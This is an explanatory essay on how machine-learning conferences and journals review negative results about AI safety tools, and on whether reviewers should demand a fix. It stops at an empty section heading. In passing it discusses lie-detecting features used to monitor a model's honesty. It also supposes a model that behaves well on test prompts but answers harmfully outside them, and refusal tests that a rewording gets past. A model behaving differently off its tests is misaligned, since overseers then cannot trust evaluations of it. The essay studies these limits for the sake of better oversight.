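# Negative results about AI safety tools in machine learning peer review

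## How conferences judge papers, and what counts as a negative result about a safety tool

A safety tool is a method for finding out whether an AI system is safe. A negative result about a safety tool is a finding that the tool does not do what people believed it did. For example, a researcher might show that a picture of "what the model looked at" stays the same after someone scrambles the model, or that a test of honesty mostly measures how much the model knows. Machine learning researchers publish such findings mainly at conferences, where other researchers review each paper before the organisers accept or reject it. Critics say this system rewards papers that offer a better method and neglects papers that report a failure. If they are right about safety tools, the published record makes the tools look more reliable than they are, and developers and governments who rely on that record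 will trust the tools too much.

### Safety tools and their use as evidence

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called internal activations. Researchers use interpretability methods to try to translate these activations into something a person can read. One such method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activations as a few active features. A researcher might find a feature that becomes active when the model writes something false, and then monitor it for signs of lying.

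Attribution methods score how much each input feature or training example contributed to a model's output. For images, the usual form is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered. A hospital could use one to check whether a chest X-ray model responds to the lungs or to a label printed in the corner of the film.

Evaluations measure a model's behaviour without examining its internals. For example, a tester might send a model 500 requests for help with building a weapon and count the refusals.

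Now compare two papers that promise too much. One oversells an image classifier. Anyone who adopts it can measure its accuracy on their own labelled pictures, see that it falls short, and go back to the old one. The other paper oversells a lie-detecting feature. People use that feature as evidence about something else, the honesty of a model, and they usually have no answer key to check it against. (If they knew by other means when the model was lying, they would hardly need the feature.)

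A made-up case shows the size of the damage. A developer thinks it as likely as not that a model has a hidden fault. The developer's tool supposedly gives a clean result for 90 per cent of sound models and for only 10 per cent of faulty ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is sound after a clean result are

$$\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})} \times \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{faulty})} = 1 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9,$$

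so the developer's confidence should rise from 50 to 90 per cent. But suppose the tool really gives a clean result for 90 per cent of faulty models as well. The second fraction is then 1, the confidence should have stayed at 50 per cent, and nothing about the clean result itself gives the mistake away. The contrast with ordinary methods is one of degree, since a benchmark score is evidence too and people choose classifiers by it. Still, a false belief about a safety tool spreads to every system that someone has checked with it.

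*Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, extends this worry to policy. It argues that because AI researchers seldom publish negative results, both they and governance experts have a poor understanding of what AI cannot yet do. The argument is based on incentives common across the sciences, such as the risk of rejection, the time it takes to write up a failure and the few citations it earns. These incentives make the scarcity plausible, but the argument does not measure it or separate safety tools from the rest of the field.

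### From submission to decision

Two of the main conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). In 2025 the main track of NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290 of them, or 24.52 per cent, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. It had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs (senior reviewers who weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision) and 199 senior area chairs. Each area chair had about 13 papers on average. Submissions were up from 9,467 in 2020, and the organisers concede that this growth has made reviewing noisier, with less experienced people in every role. Because about three in four submissions of all kinds are rejected, a single rejected negative result is not by itself evidence of bias.

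According to the NeurIPS main-track handbook (2026), authors upload an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text to OpenReview, the website both conferences use for reviewing. They also choose a contribution type, and one of the 2026 types is "Negative Results". Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, a rigorous proof can qualify as this type, but an experiment that merely had disappointing results does not.

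Reviewers bid for papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign papers with the help of matching software. Each reviewer writes an assessment, marks the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, gives an overall score from 1 to 6, and rates their own confidence. On the overall scale, a 2 is for papers with faults such as technical flaws or weak evaluation. A 3, "borderline reject", is for technically solid papers whose weaknesses outweigh their strengths, and a 5 requires high potential value for at least one sub-area of AI or a wider impact. A paper can therefore be correct and still get a low score. Reviewers can judge some of a new method's value from its benchmark gains, but for a paper showing that a tool fails, they have to guess how many people relied on the tool and what those people would do differently now.

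The area chair then writes an initial meta-review, before the authors have replied. This step is new in 2026. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, which announced it, acknowledges that area chairs' judgment "largely determines our program". In the most common case, the chair lists the concerns that the authors must answer to have a chance of acceptance. The organisers describe the list as in effect a promise that authors need not worry about anything else, though the chair may still find their answers insufficient. The chances of a paper that reports a failure could depend heavily on whether the list includes "the authors propose no fix".

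Authors first write a response of up to 10,000 characters to each review. They then discuss the paper with the reviewers and the area chair, who afterwards continue the discussion in private. Authors may report new experiments in their response, but they may not upload a revised paper, and the recommendation is still based on the original submission. The resulting scores do not always reflect reviewers' opinions. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end the discussion with authors, then staying silent or critical in the private discussion.

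Finally, the area chair revises the meta-review and settles the decision with a senior area chair, who then reviews it with the programme chairs, who run the process. An area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers must write a justification as thorough as a full review. In 2025, some chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, often successfully. Others found serious faults after the authors had responded, and highly rated papers were rejected. Some authors complained that they had no chance to answer these late objections. The organisers replied that a fair second round would add weeks to a schedule that has no room for them.

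The two conferences differ sharply in what outsiders can later read. NeurIPS publishes the reviews, the meta-reviews and the discussion with the authors for accepted papers. For a rejected paper it does so only if the authors opt in within two weeks, and the paper then appears under their names, marked as rejected. Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, counts 251 papers whose authors opted in for 2025, about 1.5 per cent of the 16,285 submissions that were not accepted. The count was 133 in 2021 and has risen slowly since.

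ICLR, by contrast, posts its reviews publicly at the start of the discussion, according to its 2027 author guidelines. Anyone with an account may comment under their own name, and authors may revise their papers during the discussion. Afterwards every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones, stays online with its authors' names. ICLR is therefore a far more informative source on how reviewers treat negative results, but a study's baseline acceptance rate depends heavily on whether it counts withdrawn papers. ICLR's retrospective on the 2026 conference (ICLR, 2026) gives an acceptance rate of 27.4 per cent (5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions). Authors withdrew 5,042 papers before a decision, and among the 13,763 papers that received one, the rate was 38.9 per cent.

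During the 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers reset every score to its value before the authors' responses, so the 2026 scores do not show whether a good response changed a reviewer's mind. They also froze the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have gone.

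### What makes a result negative

*Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), a paper that urges the field to publish more negative results, defines a result as negative when it fails to reject the null hypothesis and positive when it does reject it. The null hypothesis is the assumption that a statistical test tries to reject. In empirical machine learning, according to the paper, it is usually that a proposed method does not perform significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. If $\theta$ is the new method's true advantage, this is roughly $H_0: \theta \le 0$. The definition is stricter than everyday use, in which a result is negative when an experiment disappoints whoever ran it.

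Karl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of negative results. In a novel-method negative result, a new method does not beat the state of the art. In an existing-method negative result, an established method performs worse than people expected. Nearly all disputes about safety tools concern existing methods. Karl and colleagues write that papers on the failures of existing methods "arguably have a better standing in the community" and get published more often than papers on new methods that did not work, but they offer this as an impression, without figures. If they are right, complaints about the treatment of failed new methods, which are their main concern, cannot be applied to critiques of safety tools without separate evidence.

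The definition fits that second group badly, as the paper's own examples show. One is the 1994 paper in which Bengio and colleagues analysed vanishing gradients, the shrinking of the training signal as it passes back through many steps of a recurrent network. Another is adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. Neither finding was a new method that failed to outperform others, so there was no $\theta$ to test.

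An impossibility theorem proves that no method can have a certain combination of properties. The proof involves no sample or significance level, so it has no null hypothesis to reject.

The opposite problem also arises, because a test can establish a failure by rejecting a hypothesis. Suppose the makers of a lie detector claim that it catches at least 80 per cent of a model's lies. A critic takes that claim as the null hypothesis, runs the detector on 200 known lies, and finds that it catches 120. If the claim were true, the detector should have caught about 160, give or take 6, and a count of 120 or lower would occur far less than once in a million tries. The critic therefore rejects the null hypothesis. Statisticians would call that a strong positive result, even though it shows that the tool does not work as claimed. Karl and colleagues do say, however, that they wrote their definition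 for papers that propose a method and measure its performance.

A definition that covers all these cases is that a negative result is a finding that a method, claim or measure does not do what people believed it did. Somebody must have held that belief, preferably in print, and the finding must bear on it. A private hunch that came to nothing does not qualify. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) adds that a valuable negative result tests a clearly stated hypothesis under controlled conditions and is more than a missing improvement. This is best read as a standard of quality, because a sloppy demonstration that a tool fails is still a negative result, though reviewers are right to reject it.

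### Five kinds, and what each can prove

Null results are the easiest negative results to overinterpret. Suppose forty people search for a fault that researchers have planted in a model. Twelve of the twenty with an interpretability tool find the fault, compared with ten of the twenty without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −21 to +41. That is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a tool that raises success from 50 per cent to 91 per cent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states the general rule that a negative result means something only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the predicted effect, and should otherwise be recorded as inconclusive.

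A larger study could be more conclusive. With a thousand people in each group, and 510 successes against 500, the interval runs from about −3 to +5 points. If people would use the tool only for a gain of at least 10 points, that study has ruled out a worthwhile benefit for this fault and these users. Formally, it has rejected the hypothesis that the benefit is 10 points or more, which makes the null result evidence that the tool failed. The study doesn't test other faults or users with more training.

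A sanity check is a test that any valid method should pass, so one clear failure is enough to show that a method is invalid. In the standard example, which has been applied to saliency maps, researchers replace a model's learned weights with random numbers, erasing whatever the model had learned. If the map looks much as it did before, it cannot have been showing what the model learned. Researchers don't need a large sample of users or a rival method to run this test.

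The argument then depends on the premise that every valid method must pass the test, and defenders of a tool will usually attack that premise. Perhaps any reasonable map would highlight the outline of the bird in the photograph, whether or not the model has been trained. Somebody also has to decide how similar two maps may be before the method fails, which requires a measure of similarity that has its own problems. Passing the test also proves little, because a map can change when the weights change and still mislead.

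A critic can accept that a tool does something and still show that it loses to a simple baseline. The baseline might be a linear classifier on the same activations, or a random baseline, which is a version of the tool with its learned parts replaced by random values. If the baseline matches or beats the tool, the tool's performance on that task doesn't justify its learned or elaborate part. A tie is a kind of null result, so it needs the same check on sensitivity. The tool may still do better on other tasks or after better tuning, or it may offer something the score doesn't measure, such as an explanation a person can follow.

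*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) summarises a review by McGreivy and Hakim that shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. They read 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93 per cent claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and 79 per cent of those claims, or roughly 60 articles, relied on weak baselines. The subfield is far from AI safety and the percentages do not transfer, but the baseline can bias comparisons of safety tools too, in either direction. An author can make a new tool look better by neglecting the baseline, and a critic can make it look worse by tuning the baseline at length and running the tool on its default settings. Readers therefore need the same tuning records from the critic as from the inventor.

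Impossibility theorems have the widest reach because they can cover tests that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment could do. For example, let $T$ be a finite set of test prompts and $f$ any model. There exists another model $g$ that gives the same answers as $f$ on every prompt in $T$ and a harmful answer to some prompt outside it. An evaluation that uses only the answers to $T$ must give $f$ and $g$ the same score, so it cannot by itself guarantee good behaviour outside $T$.

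The theorem's conclusion depends on its assumptions, and it does not show whether training ever produces a model like $g$. It also rules out less than it seems to, because testers can still get a guarantee that is weaker than certainty about every prompt but good enough for many purposes. If they draw 3,000 prompts at random from those that users actually send, and the model gives no harmful answer, they can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is below about 0.1 per cent. Readers of any impossibility result can check which property it rules out, and whether anyone needs that property or could settle for a slightly weaker one.

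A refutation is an argument, backed by evidence, that a specific claim in a specific paper is wrong, so unlike the kinds above, it is defined by its target. The evidence can come from any of those kinds or from something more mundane, like a bug in the code or test data that leaked into training. Because the question is so narrow, the conclusion can be close to certain, but it may settle little about the tool. The claim can be true even if the experiment behind it was broken, and a method may still work after its most famous demonstration has been refuted.

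A paper that refutes earlier work may be reviewed by the people who wrote that work, because conferences look for reviewers with expertise in a paper's topic. The NeurIPS rules on conflicts of interest cover family and close friends, doctoral advisers and their students, recent co-authors, and colleagues at the same institution. They don't list having written the refuted paper as a conflict, although they include a provision for declaring other conflicts that would seriously compromise a fair review.

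### Two hard cases

Some papers introduce a benchmark and report, as their main finding, that a popular method does worse than a baseline on it. By the definition above, this finding is a negative result, provided that people expected the method to do well at this sort of task. The paper as a whole is harder to classify because it also contributes a new resource. A reviewer who dislikes purely negative papers can accept this one for its benchmark, so its acceptance is weak evidence that papers offering only a negative result get accepted. It may also be missing from counts based on main-track figures, which exclude the separate Datasets and Benchmarks track that NeurIPS ran in 2025 with its own chairs and criteria. It is therefore sensible to classify the finding as a loss to a baseline and record the new resource separately. The benchmark is also the newest and least examined part of the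 paper, so it may be at fault when an established method does badly on it.

Other papers show that a metric is faulty without showing that the method it measured is faulty. Researchers sometimes grade a saliency map by blanking out the pixels it ranks highest and recording how far the model's confidence falls. Suppose a critic shows that confidence falls just as far whichever pixels are blanked out, because a picture full of holes resembles nothing in the model's training data. This is a negative result about the metric. A high grade is now equally probable for a good map and a useless one, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and belief in the saliency method should return to what it was before anyone reported the grade. If the grade was the only support for the method, the method is now untested, not refuted, and the experiment does not justify claiming that saliency maps do not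 work.

When the safety tool is an evaluation, the metric is the tool, so a flaw in the metric is a failure of the tool. Suppose a tester counts how often a model refuses dangerous requests. If the model refuses anything containing the word "explosive", including a question about the history of mining, but complies with a dangerous request reworded to avoid that word, then the refusal count does not measure what people thought it did, and the evaluation has failed. This failure removes a reason to think the model is safe, but someone still has to find out by other means whether it is dangerous.

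## The demand for an alternative: written rules and arguments

The demand for an alternative is a reviewer's requirement that a paper showing that a method fails also offer a fix or a better method. For example, researchers might find that a popular lie-detecting feature becomes just as active when a language model writes fiction as when it lies. A conference reviewer might find the experiments convincing but still require the researchers to supply a detector without this fault.

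Some comments mention a fix without demanding one. A reviewer who would like to see a better detector but recommends acceptance without it is making a suggestion. If a paper recommends that developers switch to another detector, a reviewer who asks for evidence that it works is only asking for support for the paper's own claim.

### Four requests that resemble the demand

A reviewer might ask why the feature responds to fiction. The authors could show that it tracks invented names and still have no better detector to offer. Conversely, an engineer may find by trial and error that averaging several features removes the fault, without learning what caused it.

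A reviewer who complains that everyone already suspected the failure wants surprise. No fix would help, because a repaired detector does not make the old one's failure any less expected. If the complaint is that the authors tested a single model, the reviewer wants more experiments, and results from four more models might settle the matter. A reviewer who finds the paper hostile to the detector's inventors wants a constructive tone, which the authors could achieve by rewriting a few paragraphs. (Some reviewers may feel that a paper is constructive only if it ends with a solution, and then the complaint about tone has turned into the demand for an alternative.)

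Real comments are often vaguer. "The paper offers little beyond the negative finding" could be a request for an explanation or a polite demand for a fix. An editor or author can tell which by asking what addition to the paper would change the reviewer's recommendation. The 2026 review form for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) includes a similar test. Reviewers number their questions to the authors and explain how possible answers would change their evaluation.

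The demand is also much harder to meet in time than the other requests. For its 2027 conference, ICLR gave authors two weeks, from 29 October to 11 November, to answer reviews and revise their papers. Reviewers and area chairs may ignore revisions that differ significantly from the original paper. In two weeks, authors can run a detector on more models, but they are unlikely to invent and test a better one, and the area chair could disregard it if they did. So a reviewer who makes the demand is usually recommending rejection, whether or not they mean to.

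### NeurIPS 2026: surprise in place of a fix

To encourage a wider range of papers, NeurIPS asked main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types for its 2026 conference (NeurIPS, 2026). Most papers fall under General. The others are Theory, Use-Inspired (for work designed around a specific real-world application), Concept & Feasibility (for highly original ideas too large to validate in one paper) and Negative Results. Reviewers fill in the same form for every paper but interpret its criteria according to the paper's type. Nobody can change the type after submission.

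NeurIPS does not require a Negative Results paper to offer an alternative. Authors "need not identify a path to mitigate the negative finding", and can leave that to future work. They must, however, ground the result in deeper analysis, either with a rigorous proof or by combining careful experiments with conjectures that have some conceptual basis. The finding must also change how the community approaches an important question, and it must be surprising, meaning that it runs counter to a popularly held understanding. NeurIPS gives the example that a linear classifier cannot separate classes whose boundary is nonlinear. This result is provable, clear and important, but it fails on originality because readers already know it or would not be surprised by it.

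NeurIPS offers two published papers as examples to follow. In 2017 Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score cannot in general satisfy several fairness criteria at once. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues used experiments and a theoretical analysis to argue that the usual explanations of why classical models work on new data cannot account for why neural networks do. They only speculated about the true explanation, so the "deeper analysis" evidently doesn't have to end in a complete one. Negative results about safety tools usually come from experimental tests of one particular tool, and neither paper is such a test. NeurIPS does call an experimental paper on health AI a negative result, but assigns it to the separate Evaluations & Datasets Track.

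Suppose researchers show by careful experiments that a widely used safety tool fails, as many specialists already suspected. The researchers have no fix, but the NeurIPS rule doesn't require one. The finding is significant because the tool is popular, and if they also tested a conjecture about the cause, they have probably done enough analysis. But NeurIPS tries to assign papers to reviewers who know the topic, so the reviewers may well have suspected the failure themselves, and on a literal reading of the rule they should then mark the paper down for originality. The researchers could answer that a suspicion among specialists is not a popular understanding, and that most of the tool's users still trusted it.

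How surprising the finding is depends on what the reader expected. A standard measure of the surprise in an event of probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. If specialists had given the failure a probability of 70 per cent and developers had given it 10 per cent, the finding carries about 0.5 bits for the specialists and 3.3 bits for the developers. The developers are also the ones who would act differently because of it. Even the specialists gain something, because a developer can hardly justify withdrawing a tool from a safety assessment based only on doubts that several people expressed at a workshop.

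Selecting for surprise has a statistical cost as well. Suppose an experiment detects 80 per cent of real failures and wrongly reports a failure for 5 per cent of sound tools. If $p$ is now the probability of failure before the experiment, then the probability that a reported failure is real is

$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}.$$

This comes to 97 per cent for a failure that informed people thought 70 per cent likely, and 64 per cent for one they thought 10 per cent likely. A conference that prefers surprising negative results will therefore publish more false ones, unless its reviewers also insist on stronger evidence for them. The requirement for deeper analysis may supply some of that evidence. There is still a reasonable case for the surprise rule, since a surprising result that is true changes more minds.

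The plain case could instead be submitted as a General paper, which doesn't have to be surprising as a Negative Results paper does. The General guidelines on originality value new insights from evaluating existing methods as highly as new methods. However, only the Negative Results guidelines explicitly exempt a paper from offering a fix, so General reviewers may still ask for one. They consider whether others are likely to use or build on the ideas, and whether the paper handles a difficult task better than previous work did. NeurIPS rejects papers submitted under more than one type, so authors have to choose. Acceptance rates by type would show which choice is safer, but NeurIPS does not appear to have published any.

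### The rules elsewhere

ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, takes nearly the opposite view of surprise. It gives reviewers a numbered list of common criticisms that are often not real weaknesses. H1 is "The results are not surprising". ACL Rolling Review reasons that many findings look obvious only in retrospect and may not have been tested before. H6 is "The results are negative". Here it argues that a bias towards positive results contributes to hype, and that the community needs to know when something people could have expected to work systematically fails.

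No entry names the demand for an alternative, but two entries cover most of it. Under H13, a request for extra experiments belongs among the suggestions unless the validity of the paper's claim depends on them. Under H15, "The authors should have done [X] instead" is a valid criticism only if the authors' choices keep them from answering their question, their framing is misleading, or the question is not worth asking. For example, researchers don't need to build another lie detector to find out whether an existing one responds to fiction. Authors can report a review with these problems, and the area chair considers the report in the meta-review.

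A reviewer can still mark a paper down for lacking an alternative without saying so in the review. ACL Rolling Review asks for a soundness score, which the review must justify, and a separate "excitement" score, which reflects personal taste and needs no explicit reasons. The overall recommendation draws on both. A reviewer who finds a critique unexciting because it offers no fix can give it a low excitement score.

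ACL Rolling Review says in its call for papers that positive and negative results "have the same challenge" of showing why they are interesting and important. Its reviewers also look out for poorly tuned baselines, selective reporting and claims that go beyond the sample. Papers that criticize a method can have these faults as easily as papers that propose one.

The 2026 ICLR and ICML instructions for main-track reviewers contain no special rule for negative results. ICLR asks whether a paper contributes new knowledge and sufficient value, and it does not require state-of-the-art performance. Its reviewers may request new experiments, but these should be limited in scope, serve to validate the existing results and not significantly change the paper's content. A new method would change the content, so demanding one seems to exceed what an ICLR reviewer may request as an experiment, although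 a reviewer can still conclude that the paper has too little value without one.

At ICML, reviewers rate soundness separately from impact, and new insights from evaluating existing methods count as original. Reviewers could still demand an alternative under the criterion of significance, which covers whether others are likely to use or build on the work. The description of a "weak accept" also includes a contribution "that others are likely to build on". People often respond to a negative result by abandoning something, which a reviewer may not think of as building. In position papers, which argue for a view about the field, ICML encourages a "Call to Action" with plausible steps towards the paper's aims. This is close to a written request for a remedy, but it is optional and doesn't apply to ordinary research papers. The instructions at ICLR, ICML and ACL Rolling Review to be constructive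 or professional are addressed to reviewers, so they don't justify marking down a paper for being blunt.

The criteria of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) are the most favourable to the plain case. Its reviewers decide whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the editors deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and a reviewer who is unsure whether anyone would be interested should assume that someone would. Specialists who suspected the failure are an obvious audience. Authors whose evidence falls short of their claims may reduce the claims instead of running more experiments. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* add that a paper of modest significance can be accepted, but one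 that merely re-implements an idea others have already reproduced should not be.

TMLR also requires reviewers to mark each change they request as either critical to their recommendation or only a way to strengthen the work. The review therefore shows whether a reviewer is demanding an alternative or only suggesting one. The journal mentions "actionable lessons" as something that can make a reproducibility report worth publishing, and a negative result can provide such a lesson without an alternative, for example "do not use this detector on fiction."

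The Alignment Journal, a new journal about making AI systems act in line with human values, announced its scope in 2026. It welcomes negative results and adds that "we would like more of them". Its examples include impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees and refutations of published results. It does not ask for a fix. But its editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared. They decline without review interpretability findings that lack a formal claim about what such findings can establish, and evaluations that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance. An experiment showing that one popular detector fails on three current models might count as a welcome refutation or as a finding without enough theory. A paper reporting it would do better to state and support a general claim, for instance that no detector trained only on factual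 statements can separate lies from fiction.

### Earlier pleas for critical papers

Researchers were asking for more room for criticism well before these rules. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) objected to several habits of the field, including presenting speculation as explanation and failing to identify which part of a new method produces its gains. They wrote the paper for a debate workshop at ICML, and declared their conflict of interest when they argued that "critical writing ought to have a voice at machine learning conferences". They reasoned that a typical paper takes a problem and a way of studying it for granted, and that new algorithms or experiments are not enough to show whether the problem or the approach is valid.

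Lipton and Steinhardt also defended empirical work that proposes no algorithm. They cited, among other examples, Zhang and colleagues' demonstration that neural networks can fit randomly assigned labels, which NeurIPS chose eight years later as a model Negative Results paper. They speculated that inexperienced reviewers may be more likely to demand new architectures, and suggested that reviewers ask whether they might have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. In their example, a paper that reports one simple idea that works and two that failed deserves more credit than one that combines all three to get the same improvement without testing which of them matters.

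Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, suspected that reviewers who cannot easily judge how good a paper is answer an easier question instead, such as whether there is any obvious way to improve it. This could explain why reviewers demand an alternative from a paper that reports a failure, since fixing the failure is always an obvious improvement. As indirect support, Rogers and Augenstein pointed out that short papers, which contain fewer experiments and are easier to find fault with, had lower acceptance rates than long ones. In 2020, EMNLP, a large natural language processing (NLP) conference, accepted 16.7 per cent of short papers and 24.6 per cent of long ones. That gap fits their suspicion, but it would also appear if short papers were weaker on average.

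Rogers and Augenstein reported that reviewers of their paper were disappointed that it proposed nothing new. The pair replied that the field already had plenty of ideas for better reviewing but lacked people to carry them out. The paper appeared in *Findings*, EMNLP's second-tier publication. This is a single anecdote, and the complaint may have been fair, since the paper set out to say what could be done.

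In 2024 Karl and colleagues argued that researchers seldom re-implement and benchmark existing methods because the same effort spent on a new method is much more likely to lead to a publication. By then workshops on negative results had given critical writing some space, and both ICML and NeurIPS later accepted position papers. In the first year of its position paper track, NeurIPS selected 40 of the 496 papers it considered, about 8 per cent, which is a third of the 2025 main-track rate. The two rates cover different sorts of paper, so the gap doesn't prove that reviewers were hostile to criticism.

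### The case for requiring a fix

The best case for demanding an alternative has four premises: conferences have limited space, users need something to use, a working fix proves the diagnosis, and criticism takes little effort.

Reviewing capacity is limited. ICLR now limits each author to 20 submissions because growth has strained its review system, and from October 2026 ACL Rolling Review caps submissions at the number its reviewers can handle. This scarcity justifies ranking papers by their value, but not requiring every paper to report both a fault and a repair. Of two sound papers, the one that reports both seems the better use of a reader's time, but reporting a fault in a tool that a thousand teams use can be worth more than reporting a fault and a repair in a tool that five teams use.

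Space for papers is also less fixed than it looks. Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, yet NeurIPS described the 2025 acceptance rate as on par with previous years, so the number of accepted papers must have grown a great deal. Journals provide another route, and 64 TMLR papers are on the programme of the 2026 NeurIPS conference (NeurIPS, 2026). A supporter of the demand can rightly answer that the scarce resource is reviewers' and readers' attention, which more space does not increase. But the demand uses up more of that attention, because reviewers have to check both a diagnosis and a new method in the same nine pages.

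The premise about users is more persuasive for ordinary software than for safety tools. A company that translates documents needs some translation model, and will keep using a flawed one until a better one arrives. A developer who is deciding whether to release an AI system has the further option of waiting. Recall the developer whose confidence in a model rose from 50 to 90 per cent after a clean result from a tool that was in fact useless. Suppose that releasing a sound model is worth 1 unit and releasing a faulty one costs 4. With confidence $p$ that the model is sound, the expected value of release is

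$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. At 90 per cent the developer releases the model. A developer who learns that the tool is useless goes back to 50 per cent, holds the model back, and avoids an expected loss of 1.5 units. Nobody had to offer a replacement.

Those who demand an alternative reply that developers are under pressure to ship and that few tools are completely useless. If a clean result is still twice as likely from a sound model as from a faulty one, it should raise a developer's confidence that the model is sound from 50 to 67 per cent, and a developer who throws the tool away loses that information. A company with no recognised tool may also fall back on its staff's impressions, which could be worse. These are good reasons to ask critics how badly the tool fails, under what conditions, and what evidence it can still provide, and critics can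 answer these questions without inventing an alternative.

The premise that a fix proves the diagnosis has the most scientific merit. Suppose researchers believe that a lie detector fails because one component tracks invented names. If they remove that component and the detector then ignores fiction but still catches lies, they have much better evidence about the cause than a correlation would provide.

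Yet many negative results only need to show that the tool fails, not why it fails. If a saliency map stays the same after researchers randomise the model's weights, the test is equally convincing whether or not someone has designed a better map. Authors who do claim to know the cause can test it by changing the suspected factor, for example by writing fiction without invented names. A working fix doesn't always prove the theory behind it, either. Lipton and Steinhardt cite batch normalisation, a popular technique that improves the training of neural networks, although later work suggests that its inventors may have been wrong about why it works. They also cite Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of improvements that other researchers had credited to new architectures came from better tuning.

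A subtler defence is that authors who repair a tool have shown that they know how to operate it. Without a repair, a reader may reasonably wonder whether the tool failed or the critics used it badly. Critics can address this worry with less work by running a positive control, in which they reproduce one of the tool's published successes before they show the new failure. The claim depends on that control, so H13 allows a reviewer to ask for it.

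Finally, supporters of the demand can point out that criticizing a tool takes little effort. Experiments can fail in far more ways than they can succeed, and a bug or hasty work can produce a null result in an afternoon. If conferences accepted such papers on the same terms as new methods, they might get thousands. Requiring a fix would screen out people who had not understood the tool well enough to improve it.

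Requiring an alternative would also screen out a lot of good work. A careful critique may require re-implementing the tool, tuning it as diligently as its inventors did, and testing it on several models, all of which takes considerable effort. Carelessness can also produce a positive result, most easily through neglect of the baseline. Reviewers can guard against low-effort criticism more directly by requiring sound evidence, as they ordinarily do, and a positive control. The NeurIPS requirement of deeper analysis serves the same purpose and, unlike the demand for a fix, tests whether the authors understand the failure they report.

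### The case against requiring one

The example of the developer who waits shows that news of a failure can be valuable on its own. Other researchers also benefit, because they can stop building on the tool. Karl and colleagues compare a field that does not publish failures to a learning algorithm that gets no negative feedback, so its members spend money and computing time on things that others have already tried. Someone who favours the demand might answer that authors can post a preprint on the day they finish, without needing a conference. This reduces the harm of a rejection, but it helps less with readers outside the field, such as regulators, who may treat acceptance by a conference as a sign that they can rely on a finding.

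Finding a fault also takes different skills from fixing it. A statistician may be able to show that an evaluation measures the wrong thing without knowing how to build a better one. Lipton and Steinhardt considered a similar objection to their own high standards, that perhaps the people who generate new ideas need not be the ones who carefully collate and distil knowledge. If that excuses people who invent methods from some of the analysis, then researchers who analyse existing methods should not have to invent new ones.

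The best objection is that critics are often well placed to attempt a repair, having just spent months studying how the tool breaks, and can recruit a co-author for whatever they can't do themselves. Critical work does sometimes lead to improvements. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a study in which Chen and colleagues analysed a reading-comprehension test based on news articles. They found that a model could answer 73 per cent of the questions by looking at a single sentence, and that simpler models beat the complicated ones previously tried on the test. But these stronger baselines came out of the analysis. If Chen and colleagues had found only the flaw, users of the test would still have needed to know about it, and a search for a co-author with a better idea would have delayed the news.

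Authors with a strong negative result and a deadline may add a barely tested method because a reviewer wants a fix. Reviewers then spend their time on the method, and may reject the whole paper because the method brings only a small improvement. If they accept it, another poorly tested safety tool enters the literature, in a paper meant to warn readers about such tools. Nobody has counted how often this happens. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a similar habit of adding equations and theorems that contribute little to the argument but make a paper look technically deep. An experienced colleague once told Lipton that a paper needed more equations, as a serious comment on how reviewing works.

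A reviewer who is willing to judge a negative result by itself has no need to demand a fix. This weakens the possible defense that reviewers can ignore a weak fix when they judge the result, as some surely do.

For some negative results, authors have no alternative to offer. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right that no risk score can satisfy all of their fairness criteria outside special cases, authors can at most advise on which criterion to give up. The same can be true of experimental failures, because perhaps nobody yet knows how to build a lie detector that works.

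The demand therefore keeps unsolved faults out of conferences, a side effect its supporters probably do not intend. Suppose researchers find 100 faults in safety tools in a year and can fix 30 of them. If every reviewer enforced the demand, and no author attached a sham fix, conference readers would learn of 30 faults, each with its solution, and might reasonably conclude that the field fixes whatever it finds. They would not learn of the other 70, which remain in tools that people are using.

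## Suppression: what it would mean and what reviewing data show

Conferences would miss 70 of those 100 faults only if every reviewer demanded a fix. How many reviewers do so is an empirical question, and part of the larger question of how often the publishing system suppresses sound negative results. Suppression here means keeping such a result out of the record, delaying it, weakening it or making it hard to find, whether or not anyone intends to. For example, a reviewer may ask for a fix in good faith, or a doctoral student may drop a disappointing project because they need a paper that a conference will accept. Rejecting an unsound paper is not suppression, so measuring suppression also requires judging the quality of the papers.

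### Five routes out of the record

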